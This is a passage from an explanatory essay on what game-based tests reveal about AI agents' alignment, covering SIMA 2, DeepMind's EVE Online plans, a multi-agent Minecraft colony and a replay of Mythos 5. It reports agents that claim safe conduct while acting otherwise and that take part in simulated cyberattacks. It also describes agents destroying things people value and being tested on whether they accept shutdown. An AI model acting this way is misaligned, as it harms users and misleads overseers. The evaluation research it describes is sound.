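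The replay also supports the case for watching what agents do. A questionnaire would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was. Similarly, an agent might say it would never cut down a player's tree house and then do it while gathering wood. But the replay can't show how often a model would start such an attack, because each run began with the attack already under way. To study that, the researchers built a separate set of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios.

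Simulations outside games can be harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) describes simulated sessions that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The trouble with GPT-6 Astra in October suggests that testers will have to keep making their simulations more realistic. Greater realism would help little in Minecraft, which looks like a game however well researchers design the task.

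### An agent in games it had not trained on

Researchers can more easily measure whether an agent's skills carry over to a new world than whether its consideration for other people does. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, based on a Gemini language model, that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent trained in seven commercial games and three research worlds, including the Playhouse. The team then tested it in two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where it attempted 50 types of task.

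SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor by more than 10% (presumably percentage points) in both games. In Minecraft, it completed 26 types of task, while the earlier agent completed only two: collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

The team also recruited people who had experience with video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, these players succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The SIMA Team concluded that the agent was approaching the level of a first-time player but warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent explored poorly. People also learned the basics within two or three tasks, so their first attempts show much less skill than they would soon have had.

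The agent also improved with practice. A Gemini model scored its attempts at a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the agent trained on those scored attempts, and its scores eventually passed the team's threshold for success. The scores were based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. Whether an agent would also lose points for taking wood from somebody's house depends on how Gemini applies those criteria.

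Gemini's general knowledge was not enough for this kind of play. Without training on games, a small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the worlds where SIMA 2 had trained, and a larger one at 7.0%. Gemini 4 agents have since finished Minecraft, but by writing programs. After its training on games, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original model on other tests, by about 15% in relative terms in mathematics and about 20% in science.

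There is less evidence for worlds that differ more from familiar games. In *The Gunk*, a story-driven adventure game, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It could also walk to landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by another AI model, Genie 3. The team reported no success rates for either, and the photorealistic worlds are still simulations. None of these tests measured whether the agent respected unstated wishes, such as not taking apart someone's tree house for wood. An agent that is better at finding wood in an unfamiliar game is also better at finding the tree house, so greater skill doesn't show that it would respect those wishes.

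### EVE Online and a colony without people

Google DeepMind has since begun a research partnership around EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. Players trade, form alliances and fight wars, with lasting consequences. This could answer part of the objection about low stakes, because an agent that had spent months earning an ally's trust would have something to gain by betraying that ally. Researchers would still have to decide whether a betrayal was bad conduct or just part of the game.

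DeepMind plans to keep its agents away from EVE Online's players for now. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write in *From Atari to EVE Online* that the research begins in an offline copy of the game, "separate from live players". It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game, to study how people and agents can coexist. DeepMind would consider bringing the agents into EVE Online itself only when their capabilities are mature. Moufarek and Bolton give no dates for these steps. Gemini already helps answer new players' questions in the game, but as a help system, not as an agent playing alongside them.

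Memory will be a particular challenge. *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026) reports that SIMA 2 remembers only a fairly short stretch of interaction because DeepMind limited its memory to keep its responses fast. An agent like this couldn't keep a promise it made last week, even if it behaved well in a ten-minute test.

Some of the largest recent runs have included no people. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, that spent three hours in Minecraft trying to "build a thriving civilization". Within 90 seconds, they had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. This would have been the test that supporters want if a person had built a tree house in one of those trees.

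The agents dealt only with one another. The first agent in their directory, Ada, became the leader, and others asked her for approval. Another agent kept a record of the food and decided who could eat. Together they sent about 5,900 messages, or 33 a minute. A person who joined this colony might have found the messages hard to follow or needed permission to eat, but the run can't show how the agents would have treated a person.

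The run complicates the argument about stakes, because agents didn't necessarily act as if the stakes were low even though they were. Of the 34 deaths, 22 happened during the first night. Agents came back to life after dying and lost only what they were carrying, yet for the rest of the run they mostly stayed in shelters and took on fewer risky tasks. This was one run, and Y Combinator doesn't establish why the agents became so cautious.

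### Which findings should carry over

Mathematical results apply outside games wherever their assumptions hold. Errors in imitating people can compound in a long office task just as they do in a game kitchen, and an agent has less reason to wait for an overseer who often makes mistakes. The assumptions need to be checked in each new setting, for example whether someone can undo the agent's errors.

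Findings about people's limits should also apply fairly well outside games, since people's attention is just as limited there. The studies of programmers and of people supervising a web agent already support this, though the size of the effect may differ. For example, a nurse responsible for a patient may watch an agent more closely than a player paid ten cents per soup.

Rankings of training methods are much less likely to carry over. They changed even from one Overcooked kitchen to another, so there is little reason to expect the same method to rank first in a hospital. Another problem is that scores from team games mix teamwork with individual skill.

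Researchers need tests outside games to find out whether an agent stays honest when lying would benefit it, accepts being shut down, or takes care when the damage would be permanent. Passing a game test on any of these is weak evidence of how the agent would behave elsewhere. A failure is more informative, once researchers have ruled out a fault in the agent's tools and checked that the game didn't encourage the behaviour.

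Researchers could directly measure how well a model's behavior in a game predicts its behavior elsewhere. In Minecraft, they could ask ten models for wood when the nearest wood is a player's tree house. In a realistic copy of a home computer, they could ask the same models to free up space when the largest folder holds a family's only photographs. They could then rank the models in each test by how often they destroyed something the person would have wanted to keep. With ten models, the rank correlation between the two tests would have to be at least about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
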